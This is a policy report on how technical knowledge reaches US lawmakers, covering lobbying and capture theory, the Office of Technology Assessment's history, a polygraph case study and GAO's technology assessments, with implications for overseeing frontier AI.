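# How technical expertise reaches legislators, and what that implies for AI safety policy

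## How technical knowledge reaches lawmakers

Legislators write rules for medicines, aircraft, power stations and software, but few have worked with any of these things, so they rely on others for technical knowledge. Some of it comes from their own staff and research offices inside the legislature, and the rest from witnesses, expert panels, specialists on loan, companies and campaign groups. This dependence is easiest to see in the United States, where Congress is left to write the laws, whereas in a parliamentary system civil servants in the executive develop more of the policy. In *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, an article on the AI policy news site Transformer, Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the long-running task as professionalising a legislature of amateurs. He does not mean this as an insult, since a representative democracy calls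 for members from many backgrounds.

Artificial intelligence has made this old problem larger, because American state legislatures now consider far more AI bills than a few specialists could read closely. MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted fewer than 200 in 2023, over 600 in 2024 and 1,200 in 2025 (*Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*). Transformer reported that the 2026 total had reached 1,346 bills in 48 states by about June. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up advocacy group Engine, gives more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. Engine's count has more bills but fewer states, so the two trackers are evidently counting different things.

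Only some of these bills concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier AI bills draw on alignment expertise, the narrow field of knowledge about how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend and how to test whether they do. Congressional staff often start with much less knowledge than that. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, told Transformer that aides come to him with little more than "my boss wants to do something on AI".

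### Where a bill gets its technical content

A federal bill usually begins in a member's office. The member and a small staff decide its purpose, and the chamber's professional drafters turn that into legal text. Much of the technical content enters at this stage, in the definitions. A bill on frontier AI has to specify which models it covers, perhaps by the computing power used to train them. A poor definition can survive every later stage because few readers will notice it. The office can ask a research agency, an academic, a lobbyist or a campaign group for technical advice. It may also have a fellow, a specialist who works in the office for a fixed term and is usually paid by an outside organization.

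The bill then goes to a committee, whose staff tend to know the subject better than a member's own aides. The committee may hold hearings, where witnesses testify and answer questions, and a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it on. In *Hearings on the Hill*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You treat this stage as the main place where Congress gets information. Using records of 74,077 hearings between 1961 and 2018, they measured how much of each witness's testimony consisted of claims about policy that could in principle be shown to be false. Committees sought more of that kind of testimony in exploratory hearings than in hearings on a particular bill. Once there is a bill, the chair has a position to defend, and witnesses become useful for showing who supports it. An expert who hopes to shape a bill therefore does better to speak to the committee before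 the bill is drafted.

At the end of a hearing on AI in September 2023, the chairman, Senator Richard Blumenthal, told the witnesses that he could tie proposals in his legislative framework to specific comments by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others who had testified. He was thanking the witnesses, so this is weak evidence that testimony changed anything, but he did credit the head of a company as a source for the law that would govern it.

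Technical knowledge can also enter through amendments and the committee's report, which explains what a bill is meant to do. When amendments are offered, at markup or later on the floor, whoever has usable wording ready has the advantage.

Statutes leave much of the technical detail for executive agencies to settle after passage. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, agencies generally publish a proposed rule, invite comments from anyone, and must consider the comments they receive. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) draws on 2,664 substantive comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, government bodies and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. It is less clear how much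 such evidence influences agencies. The paper cites a study of 854 federal rules in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

Three non-partisan support agencies serve Congress. The Congressional Research Service, part of the Library of Congress, answers members' questions and writes background and legal analyses. The Government Accountability Office audits federal programmes and spending and assesses technologies. The Congressional Budget Office estimates what bills would cost and forecasts the budget and the economy. From 1972 to 1995, Congress also had an Office of Technology Assessment, dedicated to studying the effects of new technologies and the options for dealing with them.

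### What makes advice usable

Sound advice often goes unused. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, explain why with a series of imagined cases. In the first, an institutional boundary separates one scientist from one decision-maker, and the scientist has to find out which question the decision-maker faces to give relevant advice. The second case adds a scientist who disagrees with the first, so the decision-maker must judge whom to believe. The third adds a decision-maker with different interests, and both decision-makers will want to know whether the process treated them fairly. The authors derive three tests from these cases. Advice is salient if it answers a current question in time, credible if its users think it technically sound, and legitimate if they regard the process behind it as unbiased and attentive to their concerns.

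Advice that falls below the threshold on any one test tends to fail, however well it does on the others. Governments mostly ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific exercise, because the assessors had pursued questions that governments had little interest in. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took great care over peer review in its early years, but participants from developing countries still objected that it included too few of their scientists and perspectives.

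Meeting one of these tests can also make it harder to meet another. A study that politicians help to frame is more likely to answer their question than one that excludes them, but it is also more likely to look political. Including more interested groups can make the process fairer, but it can also blur the question or make other people trust the science less. An adviser to a legislature faces all these conflicts at once, because a committee's majority and minority may disagree about which experts are neutral.

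Cash and colleagues think the conflict can be managed. In south-west Nebraska, farmers and water managers chose the questions for a computer model of a shrinking aquifer, such as what a cap on pumping or a switch from corn to wheat would do. Federal and university scientists built the model and kept their own peer review. Two local intermediaries, the manager of the water district and the county's agricultural adviser, carried messages between the groups and answered to both. Several Texas districts over the same aquifer had no such link. By the late 1990s they were ready to restrict pumping but lacked the evidence to persuade their own voters. The follow-up paper, *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), concludes more generally that advice is more likely to succeed when an institution works on all three qualities together.

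### Allies, advocates and brokers

These tests concern the advice and don't explain why a legislator would agree to meet with a particular adviser. Lobbyists spend most of their time with people who already agree with them. This doesn't fit either of two older theories of lobbying, which held that groups trade campaign money for votes or that they change legislators' minds with information. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, propose that lobbying is mainly free expert labour for allies.

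Hall and Deardorff base their model on the economics of consumer choice. A legislator has limited effort, including staff time and expertise, to divide between progress on one issue, A, and progress on everything else. A budget line shows the combinations this effort can achieve, and the legislator picks the one that best suits their own aims and those of constituents. A subsidy from a lobbyist moves the line, while persuasion would change the aims. If a lobbyist supplies material for a speech the legislator had already planned, the line shifts outward in parallel, and the legislator may spend most of the saved time on other matters. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying is more like a matching grant, because the lobbyist's help grows with the effort the legislator puts into A. The line then pivots, so each hour on A produces more progress than before and the legislator shifts effort towards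 it.

Suppose a lobbyist brings a sympathetic member a good idea for an amendment. The member tells an assistant to drop other work, develop the details with the lobbyist, write a speech and look for supporters. Nobody has changed their mind, but the amendment now exists and the office has put off a less important issue. The model predicts that lobbyists will concentrate on their strongest allies, seldom lobby uncommitted members and leave opponents alone. It also explains why groups with no campaign money get meetings, because research and drafting help are useful in themselves. This is encouraging for a small organisation of AI specialists, provided some member already cares about their subject.

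Hall and Deardorff's theory assumes that legislators can tell what a group wants. They consider this assumption safe because most groups' positions are public and lobbyists known for lying soon lose access. It seems less safe for highly technical clauses, where a legislator's office may share a group's declared aim but be unable to see that the group's proposed definition would exempt most of the AI models the legislator had in mind.

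In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the political scientist Roger Pielke sorts advisers by how they affect the range of choices. An issue advocate tries to narrow it, often to one preferred outcome. An "honest broker of policy alternatives" tries to clarify or widen it and leaves the choice to others. A pure scientist stays out of the decision, and a science arbiter answers factual questions on request. A review in American Scientist repeats his example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. The pure scientist describes a healthy diet, the arbiter waits for questions like a hotel concierge, the advocate recommends a favourite restaurant, and the broker provides information on all the restaurants.

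Pielke considers advocacy fundamental to democracy, but he objects to "stealth" advocates, who present a policy preference as though it followed from the science. He also doubts that one person can be an honest broker on a heated subject, since everyone has biases and incomplete knowledge. He would give the job to committees with some standing and good links to policymakers. Tran and colleagues use his categories to interpret the evidence in AI comments, although citations are an imperfect guide to these categories because a long list of references can support a single policy as easily as several.

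### Capture and persuasion

Most worries about expert advice from companies are about capture, where policy serves a regulated industry, or another organised group, instead of the public. People often use the word loosely for any decision that a company likes. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define it much more strictly: regulation must consistently or repeatedly turn away from the public interest and towards the industry's, and the industry must have intended this and acted to bring it about. Anyone alleging capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others could contest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

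An industry's gain from a rule is weak evidence of capture, because good rules benefit some firms too. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railroad commission, since it would come to share the railroads' views as it aged. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but it shows only that one interested observer expected capture. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or with a complete replacement, from weak capture, where industry influence reduces a rule's benefits but doesn't eliminate them. They suspect that weak capture is common.

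This report uses "information capture" to mean capture that works through dependence, where lawmakers hear mainly from those with a stake because few others know the facts. In *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry*, the political scientist Nolan McCarty models a field where the firm holds most of the knowledge about what different policies would do and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm. The legal scholar Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the phrase for a different problem, in which participants overload an agency with so much technical material that poorer groups drop out and the best-resourced party prevails, sometimes without intending to. Too little information and too much can both leave officials dependent on the same few companies. But Carpenter and Moss would not accept either alone as proof of capture,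 because dependence only creates an opportunity for capture and they want evidence that someone used it.

Ordinary persuasion differs from dependence and capture largely in whether anyone can check the claims. A developer might tell a committee that a proposed testing rule would cost ten times what its sponsor expects. If staff take the figures to a rival firm and two universities, which confirm them, and the committee then changes the rule, that is persuasion, even though the company gains. If staff know nobody else who could judge the figures, they are dependent on the company, even if it is right. If the company slanted the figures and the resulting law repeatedly favours it at the public's expense, this can fairly be called capture.

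### Why alignment expertise is a hard case

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists three conditions that make an industry prone to capture: rapid innovation, an information gap between firms and regulators, and concentrated resources. AI meets all three. One difficulty specific to alignment is that many of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them. Transformer points out that Congress could not match their salaries and stock packages. Hammond notes that Nvidia likewise has plenty of chip experts and a direct commercial interest in the rules on selling chips. Asking independent experts still works as a precaution, but there are few to ask.

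Independent researchers also have less access to evidence. Developers run many of the most informative tests on their own models, some of them before release, and have considerable control over which results they publish. An outside researcher may understand the methods as well as anyone at the company and still not know what it found. Legislators can seldom evaluate such work directly, so they rely on what Cash and colleagues call credibility by proxy, judging a claim by the people and organisations behind it. With alignment, the proxies conflict because the source with the best access to the evidence is often the one with the most at stake.

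Specialists also disagree about the risks of AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, while LeCun has repeatedly dismissed such fears. A legislator can find an eminent witness for either view, and Tran and colleagues note that AI has no single body in a position to form an expert consensus. In some fields, people can learn whom to trust by checking predictions against results, as users of El Niño forecasts can do with the weather that follows. Warnings about a rare disaster can't be routinely checked this way, because both people who are worried and people who aren't might predict years without one.

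Technical findings also go out of date quickly. A test result describes a particular model, and developers may have replaced that model before a committee finishes with a bill. Lawmakers can write today's best test into the statute, where it will become outdated, or they can state a general duty and let an agency or standards body fill in the technical detail later. The second approach keeps the law current, but it also moves the decisions that most need alignment expertise to a stage that gets less public attention and where companies can afford to keep specialists involved.

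## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a small agency that worked at the request of congressional committees. It remains the fullest American trial of a legislature employing its own technical experts, and members of Congress still introduce bills to revive it.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

Federal spending on research grew quickly in the early 1960s, and most of the people who could explain the new programmes to Congress worked for the president. George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained in 1963 that members had to take a great deal on faith. Senator Edward Bartlett added that committees often got their expert advice from the scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, follows this complaint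 through a decade of hearings and considers it the main reason Congress set up OTA. Legislators were vulnerable to information capture, though by the executive branch rather than an industry.

Congress took several years to create an agency. A 1964 staff study recommended making better use of the National Academy of Sciences and hiring more technically trained staff. The idea Congress eventually adopted came from Emilio Daddario, a Connecticut Democrat who chaired a science subcommittee and worried about technology's side effects, especially on the environment. From 1966 he promoted "technology assessment", the study of a technology's good and bad effects early enough for lawmakers to act on them.

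Some critics of Daddario's bill thought the job impossible. Larry Ruff, an economist, told the subcommittee that human societies were too complex for any committee to work out the effects of a technology, even one already in use, and that charging polluters a fee would do more good. Industry leaders feared that the office would in effect regulate them, and talked of "technology harassment". Daddario replied that it would supply information and have no regulatory role. By the time the House debated the bill in February 1972, its sponsors were presenting it mostly as a counterweight to the executive branch. Charles Mosher, a senior Republican on the science committee, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the agencies' experts.

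### Who ran it and who could ask

Members were also wary of creating a rival to Congress. One Republican objected on the floor to a description of OTA's board as a "policymaking body", and the sponsors quickly agreed that the board would make no policy for Congress. The 1972 Act put the office under members' control. Six senators and six representatives sat on the Technology Assessment Board, three from each party in each chamber, along with OTA's director, who had no vote. The chair alternated between the House and the Senate with each new Congress. The board appointed the director for up to six years and could dismiss the director sooner.

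An outside advisory council had ten public members, mostly eminent scientists, engineers or administrators, plus the heads of the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office). The council reviewed OTA's work when the board asked it to. Daddario later admitted that Congress had created the council in "a hurried effort" to bring in public views and had never properly defined its role.

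OTA could begin an assessment only at the request of a committee chair, the board, or the director in consultation with the board. A chair could also forward a request from the committee's senior minority member or from a majority of its members. Ordinary members of Congress could not request an assessment on their own. *Science and Congress*, an essay in The New Atlantis, says that in practice OTA also wanted the senior minority member to agree to each request, and that the board then had to approve it. These rules kept out frivolous and openly partisan requests, but they also gave a few leading members of each party control of the agenda. Kunkle argues that this tight control turned Daddario's early-warning system into an information service that only responded to requests.

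According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, OTA's first appropriation, for fiscal year 1974, was $2 million, and its last full one, for 1995, was $21.3 million. From 1985 Congress capped the staff at 143. Staff figures of around 200 for the 1990s probably include contractors, on whom OTA relied for knowledge of fast-moving fields. OTA issued about 750 products, including background papers, technical memoranda, case studies and workshop proceedings. Only a few hundred were book-length assessments. In OTA's mature years, a typical project cost about half a million dollars.

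### The polygraph study, from request to law

One of the better documented studies concerns the polygraph, or lie detector. On 3 February 1983 Jack Brooks, the Democratic chairman of the House Committee on Government Operations, wrote to OTA with the support of Frank Horton, the committee's senior Republican. The Pentagon was then planning to test far more of its employees. In March President Reagan issued a directive letting agencies require polygraph tests in leak investigations and punish anyone who refused. The General Accounting Office later calculated that the directive could expose more than 2.5 million people to testing.

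Brooks asked OTA only what the scientific literature showed about the polygraph's validity, meaning how accurately it separates truth from deception. OTA could answer that question with evidence, and the committee kept the more political questions of whether the tests were useful, constitutional or ethical.

OTA then appointed an advisory panel of twelve people who were unlikely to agree. David Lykken, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, was a leading critic of the usual test, and David Raskin of the University of Utah was one of its main academic defenders. The panel also included the president of a polygraph firm and an official from the public employees' department of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation, whose members might have to take the tests. A psychologist from the State University of New York chaired the panel, which advised OTA. OTA took sole responsibility for the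 result.

Contractors did much of the research. Leonard Saxe, a psychologist at Boston University, was the principal investigator and wrote the study with two of the university's graduate researchers, one of whom joined OTA's staff before it was published. An OTA project director supervised them. The researchers examined earlier reviews, field studies of real investigations and laboratory simulations, and surveyed federal agencies about how they used polygraphs, but ran no experiments. OTA also took information, advice or comments on drafts from the organisations with most to lose, including the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency, the Federal Bureau of Investigation and the American Polygraph Association, and from a civil liberties group.

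The study, *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983), gave no single accuracy figure, because a polygraph test's accuracy depends on the examiner, the questions and the purpose as much as on the instrument. In investigations of specific crimes, the test did better than chance but had substantial error rates. Among 28 studies that met OTA's standards, the share of guilty people correctly identified ranged from 17 to 100 per cent. OTA found only four studies relevant to screening employees, the Pentagon's main interest. All four had serious weaknesses, and none had measured the test's validity for that purpose.

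OTA also explained why screening would go wrong even with a very good test. Suppose an agency tests 1,000 people, of whom 50 are guilty, and the test is right 95 per cent of the time for guilty and innocent people alike. It catches about 47 of the guilty and also flags 5 per cent of the 950 innocent people, or about 47, so half of those who fail are innocent. If *a* is the accuracy and *p* the proportion who are guilty, the guilty share of those who fail is *ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*)). That share falls quickly as guilt becomes rarer. With one guilty person in 1,000, the same test would flag more than 50 innocent people for every guilty one it caught.

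In July, meanwhile, Brooks gave OTA time to answer by securing an amendment to the defence bill that stopped the Pentagon from putting its new rules into effect before 15 April 1984. OTA presented its findings at a hearing on 19 October, eight and a half months after the request, and published them in November. The committee's own report, *The Administration's Initiatives to Expand Polygraph Use and Impose Lifelong Censorship* (1983), drew heavily on the study but went beyond OTA's conclusion that the research did not establish the test's validity for screening. The committee concluded that the government should drop the plans. Six Republicans dissented, including Robert Walker, who would be one of OTA's prominent critics twelve years later.

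Brooks probably needed little persuading, since his committee had already judged the scientific case for the polygraph inadequate in 1965 and again in 1976. OTA gave him labour and evidence for something he already wanted to do. This resembles the subsidy that Hall and Deardorff describe, except that Congress paid for it and the senior Republican had backed the request, which made the evidence harder to dismiss as the chairman's own.

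The House Committee on Education and Labor (1987) held a hearing on whether lie detectors worked well enough for use in the workplace. In 1988, five years after OTA's study, Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act. The Act strictly limits testing by private employers but exempts government agencies, whose employees had been the subject of the original request. The New Atlantis gives OTA's findings a significant part of the credit for the Act. That is plausible, since the study was the standard scientific review of the subject, but organised labour also wanted limits, and nobody can say how Congress would have voted without the study.

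The polygraph study was unusual in having no chapter of policy options, because it was a technical memorandum confined to the science. Full assessments normally set out several courses of action with the likely consequences of each, and recommended none. In 1994, for example, OTA examined the Social Security Administration's plan to spend more than $1 billion on new computers. It found the upgrade sound but concluded that the agency had not thought enough about how staff would use the machines. Congress used OTA's options and saved several hundred million dollars. Some members found the format frustrating, and one leading congressman complained to the New York Times that they needed "clear strategic advice." But a recommendation would have pleased one side of most committees and annoyed the other.

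Few OTA studies had effects as easy to trace as these. *In Memoriam* (Houghton, 1995), a tribute that the New York Republican Amo Houghton put in the Congressional Record, links OTA's work to debates on the 1980 Energy Security Act, the Clean Air Act and the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. It adds that one study of climate change helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. Houghton wrote as a supporter who had fought to save the agency, and contributing to a debate is a weaker form of influence than changing a law. But a list of statutes leaves out the studies that persuaded Congress not to act. It also leaves out OTA's briefings, which mattered because members had little time for long reports. One senator asked John Gibbons, OTA's longest-serving director, whether even its one-page summaries could be cut to fit on an index card.

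### Losing trust and winning it back

OTA had started badly. Several board members placed their own aides on its staff, so outsiders had reason to suspect that its studies reflected those members' wishes. Most of the suspicion fell on Senator Edward Kennedy, who had secured OTA's first funding and chaired the board for its first two years and again from 1977. In May 1977 Daddario, OTA's first director, abruptly resigned. Press reports claimed that Kennedy had forced him out to make room for an aide. A Republican board member quit a week later, calling the office a "one-man operation", and the New York Times columnist William Safire predicted a stream of studies showing that Kennedy was right about everything. Kennedy denied trying to take over, and Daddario denied being forced out, but appropriators still cut the budget.

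The next director, Russell Peterson, was a former Republican governor of Delaware with a doctorate in chemistry. The heads of the national scientific academies had warned him not to take the job unless he could hire and fire staff. He ended the practice of placing aides, although by his account one senator threatened to halve OTA's budget if he did. Peterson replied that he would rather have half the money and a credible organisation. He also asked more than 5,000 outsiders what OTA should study and drew up a list of large, long-range subjects. The list was closer to Daddario's original idea than anything the office had done before, and it included population growth and contraception. This led to a bitter quarrel with Senator Orrin Hatch, a member of the board, and Peterson left in early 1979. His deputy later said that Peterson's environmental convictions had got in the way of objective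 analysis.

Gibbons, a physicist, took over that year and stayed until 1993. He kept OTA out of partisan fights and built relationships with both parties. The board left hiring and the choice of advisory panels to the office. By 1991, a joint project of the American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution, two think tanks with different politics, had found that members of both parties considered OTA highly credible. The project's passage on OTA, quoted in Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019), attributes much of this credibility to OTA's avoidance of firm stands on policy.

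OTA had faced its hardest test in 1984, a year after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from nuclear missiles. That April, OTA published a background paper on space-based lasers and similar weapons by Ashton Carter, a physicist working under contract who later became secretary of defence. Carter concluded that the prospect of an effective shield was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper. Gibbons sent it to three reviewers, who commended it and advised him to stand by it, and OTA refused. *Demand is the Hard Part* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes this as the moment when OTA proved its independence.

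The episode showed that OTA would not give way to the executive branch, as Congress had intended when it created the office. But one contractor had written the paper, without OTA's usual advisory panel or consultation with interested groups. That year the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, praised OTA's general quality control but accused staff of trying to discredit the missile plan. It also described the three reviewers as unsympathetic to missile defence. A panel like the one for the polygraph study, with a committed supporter of the programme on it, would have made that charge harder to sustain. OTA's fuller studies in 1985 and 1988 were also pessimistic, and the later one gave Democrats arguments for scaling the programme back. Senator Jesse Helms called OTA's work on the subject "pernicious and distorted". Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in the House as a Democrat,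 thought OTA had simply seen that the technology would not work as claimed and had said so. On this view, OTA lost Republican support because it was right, and careful procedure could have reduced that loss but not prevented it.

### Why Congress closed it

In November 1994 Republicans won both chambers for the first time in forty years, after their House candidates had promised to cut Congress's own spending. House and Senate negotiators agreed on 27 July 1995 to leave OTA out of the next year's budget, and it closed on 29 September. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment*, several votes on saving OTA were close, and the Republican senators Chuck Grassley and Ted Stevens supported the office while the Democrat Harry Reid was a strong critic.

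The official reason for closing OTA was to save money. The American Institute of Physics's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995) reported that Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA cost about $22 million, which was 11 per cent of the proposed cut but less than 1 per cent of the budget. Congress could have saved that much in many other places, but closing an entire agency was something the new majority could show to voters. The Foundation for American Innovation considers this symbolism by far the main cause, though it doesn't fully explain why Republicans chose OTA over other agencies.

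Ron Packard, who managed the bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but argued that the office duplicated other agencies and that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office could do the same work. Senators had raised this complaint in 1979, and opponents had raised it before OTA existed. Little in the record supports this complaint. The Congressional Research Service answered questions so quickly that one employee recalled two weeks' work counting as a "major project". The General Accounting Office mostly audited what government had already done. The National Academies wrote authoritative studies, but their committees normally had to agree on a recommendation and often took longer than OTA.

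The Senate's own appropriators gave a reason to doubt that OTA was a duplicate. Houghton had proposed moving OTA's work into the Congressional Research Service, with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million. (The Congressional Research Service's history says the House rejected this amendment, but a Senate report quoted in the same history says the House adopted it.) The Senate committee refused because it considered the two bodies' purposes and methods "quite different" and thought a merger would damage the research service.

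The charge of slowness was fairer. Full studies usually took 18 to 24 months, and a Congress lasts 24, so a committee that requested a study in its first spring might not get it until after the next election. Walker, who by 1995 chaired the House science committee, said that studies often arrived after Congress had decided. Roger Herdman, OTA's last director, conceded to the New York Times that this sometimes happened, but pointed out that staff would testify or write interim papers on request. Former staff also argued that OTA dealt with slow problems, "termites in the basement" as one put it, which would still be there in the next Congress. The polygraph study shows that OTA could answer a limited question in under nine months.

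Many Republicans also thought OTA was biased, though according to The New Atlantis they rarely gave this as their public reason. They remembered the dispute over missile defence, and a few still associated OTA with Kennedy. Some of OTA's supporters partly agree about the bias. Richard Sclove argued in a study for the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, that OTA made policy analysis look more objective than it can be, since someone always has to decide which effects to examine and how much they matter. Yet Democrats had complained too, about OTA's work on deregulation, and advocates on both sides cited its studies of the North American Free Trade Agreement and of Oregon's Medicaid programme. Resentment alone had not been enough to end OTA's funding, which survived Republican control of the Senate from 1981 to 1987, through the worst of the missile dispute. But it probably made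 OTA an easier choice once the party needed something to cut.

OTA also had few members who would miss it. Gibbons told Leary (1995), "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." Leary's article, *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*, reported that many newly powerful Republicans knew little about OTA because its rules had kept it away from most members. No House Republican had chaired a committee since the 1950s, so the party's new chairs had never been able to send OTA a request on their own. The party's many first-term members hardly knew it existed.

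The Federation of American Scientists makes this the central explanation. It argues that OTA earned credibility and legitimacy but never salience, using the terms of Cash and colleagues. That seems too strong. The polygraph study answered a current question in time for the committee to use the findings, and Houghton counted 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees that OTA served each year. Its work was salient to the people who could order it, but they were a small group, and many of them lost their chairmanships at the same time in 1995.

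### Neutrality as a way to survive

The political scientist Bruce Bimber offered an explanation for OTA's caution in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996). He argues that whether experts become more partisan as they get closer to power depends on the institution they serve, while the usual view was that politics corrupts them regardless. An adviser to the president has one master and benefits from loyalty, but an agency of Congress answers to two parties, two chambers and dozens of committees, any of which may one day control its budget. If it openly helps one side, it makes enemies who can hurt it later. Neutrality was therefore OTA's strategy for survival, whatever its staff privately believed. The agency's history fits this argument well. OTA appeared most partisan when a few board members had their own people inside, and it became more neutral as it learned to serve both parties.

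Even if neutrality was a survival strategy, OTA didn't survive, partly because neutrality reduces the number of enemies without creating defenders. A committee chair and the chair's opponents may both be grateful for balanced options, but neither has a particular reason to use political capital to defend the office that wrote them. The lobbyists Hall and Deardorff describe have an advantage here, because a legislator who loses a helpful ally notices at once.

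Bimber also observed that OTA's role in the policy process was less formal and less institutionalised than that of its sister agencies. The Congressional Budget Office must also be neutral, and its estimates anger both parties, but Congress needs cost estimates for its bills and would have to find another source if it closed the office. No bill had to wait for an OTA study, so Congress could close OTA without changing any step in how it made laws. The loss would show only gradually, as some questions went unasked.

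The strategy also depended on power in Congress staying divided among many people who each had some use for OTA. In 1995 the House leadership under Newt Gingrich was unusually strong and had its own programme. Gingrich believed that members should talk to scientists directly and regarded OTA as an unnecessary middleman. He was a keen reader of science and may have managed well enough without OTA. Most members could find a scientist to call but could not tell whether another would disagree, which was the problem OTA's panels had addressed.

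### What happened to the witness lists

If Gingrich was right, committees that lost OTA should have gone to outside experts more often. Ban, Park and You tested this in *How Are Politicians Informed?*, using their records of congressional hearings. They later developed the work into *Congressional Capacity and the Search for Specialized Information* (2024), the seventh chapter of their book *Hearings on the Hill*.

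Their method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change over the same period in a group mostly unaffected by it, so anything that affects both groups equally cancels out. The affected group was the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology, both of which had relied heavily on OTA. The comparison group was the other House committees, some of which had hardly used it. The Small Business Committee, for instance, requested one report between 1990 and 1995. The data cover roughly 10,000 legislative hearings from 1987 to 2000, and the outcome of most interest is the percentage of witnesses who came from universities and think tanks.

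Before 1995 the share of research witnesses moved in parallel in the two groups of committees, as the method requires. Afterwards the share in the two OTA-dependent committees fell relative to the others. The drop was 4.6 percentage points in the Congress of 1995–96, 1.7 points in the next and 3.7 in the one after that. Research witnesses had made up 7.3 per cent of all witnesses before the closure, so these drops range from about 24 per cent to more than 60 per cent of the earlier share. The two committees also called about two fewer witnesses per hearing in 1995–96, but that difference faded.

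Ban and colleagues think that OTA's staff had helped committees find their way around the scientific community, so losing them made outside experts harder to find and to choose between. On this account, in-house experts increase a legislature's use of outside ones. This interpretation is reasonable, but the study can't rule out others. Congress also cut staff across all committees that year, and staff find and prepare witnesses. Those cuts may have hurt the committees that had just lost OTA more than others, in which case the fall reflects both losses. The new Republican chairs of the two committees may also have wanted different witnesses for reasons unrelated to OTA. With only two committees in the affected group, a change in one committee's preferences could account for much of the result.

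The measure is also rougher than the summary phrase "technical and scientific witnesses" implies, because it classifies witnesses by employer. A think-tank economist with views on telephone regulation counts as a research witness, but an engineer from a telephone company does not.

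## Technology offices for legislatures since 1995

Congress still wanted technology assessments after it closed OTA. From 2002 it had its auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), produce some, and the Congressional Research Service counts 16 by 2019, or roughly one a year. Members of Congress have also repeatedly introduced bills to bring OTA back, most recently on 29 October 2026. Germany and Britain have kept their small parliamentary technology offices, which date from around 1990.

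### A technology team inside the auditor

In January 2019 GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics (STAA), with 49 people and a plan to reach 140. GAO's 2025 progress report to Congress, *Science and Technology*, projected 175 staff for that year, while Transformer reports more than 100. On GAO's projection, the team is larger than OTA, which Congress capped at 143 staff. But STAA also audits federal science programmes. Between 2019 and early 2025 it published 32 technology assessments and 67 audits. It finished six assessments in 2024 and issued 23 audits in the fiscal year that ended that September.

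GAO gives first priority to studies that a law requires. Requests from committee leaders come next, and those from individual members last. GAO also starts many technology assessments itself, so that one study can serve several committees. For example, it addressed its 2023 assessment of fusion energy to four committees and eight other members who had expressed interest. OTA's director had to consult a board of legislators before starting a study, so GAO has more freedom than OTA did to look ahead and provide something closer to the early warning that Emilio Daddario wanted from OTA. But a study that nobody requested may have no committee waiting to use it.

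Each assessment follows a design handbook that GAO published in 2021 after a year of public review. Staff check the facts, and then federal agencies and outside experts from industry, universities, government and non-profit groups review the draft. Like OTA's reports, the assessments set out policy options, whereas GAO's audits recommend action, usually to an agency.

In one recent assessment of AI in forecasting storms, floods and wildfires, GAO found that machine learning was making some forecasts faster and better, but that poor data and a lack of trust held it back. GAO offered five policy options, including filling the gaps in data that can make forecasts less accurate in rural areas. The assessment is useful to a committee that oversees the weather service, but it has little to do with frontier AI.

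GAO's 2025 assessment of the environmental and human effects of generative AI came closer. GAO found that developers generally did not report how much energy and water their models used. It also listed unsafe outputs, weak accountability, loss of privacy, security flaws and bias as risks to people, but concluded that it was difficult to make firm statements about these risks, partly because developers kept important technical details private. More staff would not have solved that problem, because GAO has legal rights to federal agencies' records but no general right to a company's.

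GAO can test products that are on sale. For a 2023 audit, it bought 12 prenatal supplements and had an accredited laboratory analyse them, and 11 did not fully match their labels. The audit took less than nine months. GAO could in principle test AI models in the same way once the public can use them, but it would depend on the developer for access to an unreleased model or for the results of tests run during training.

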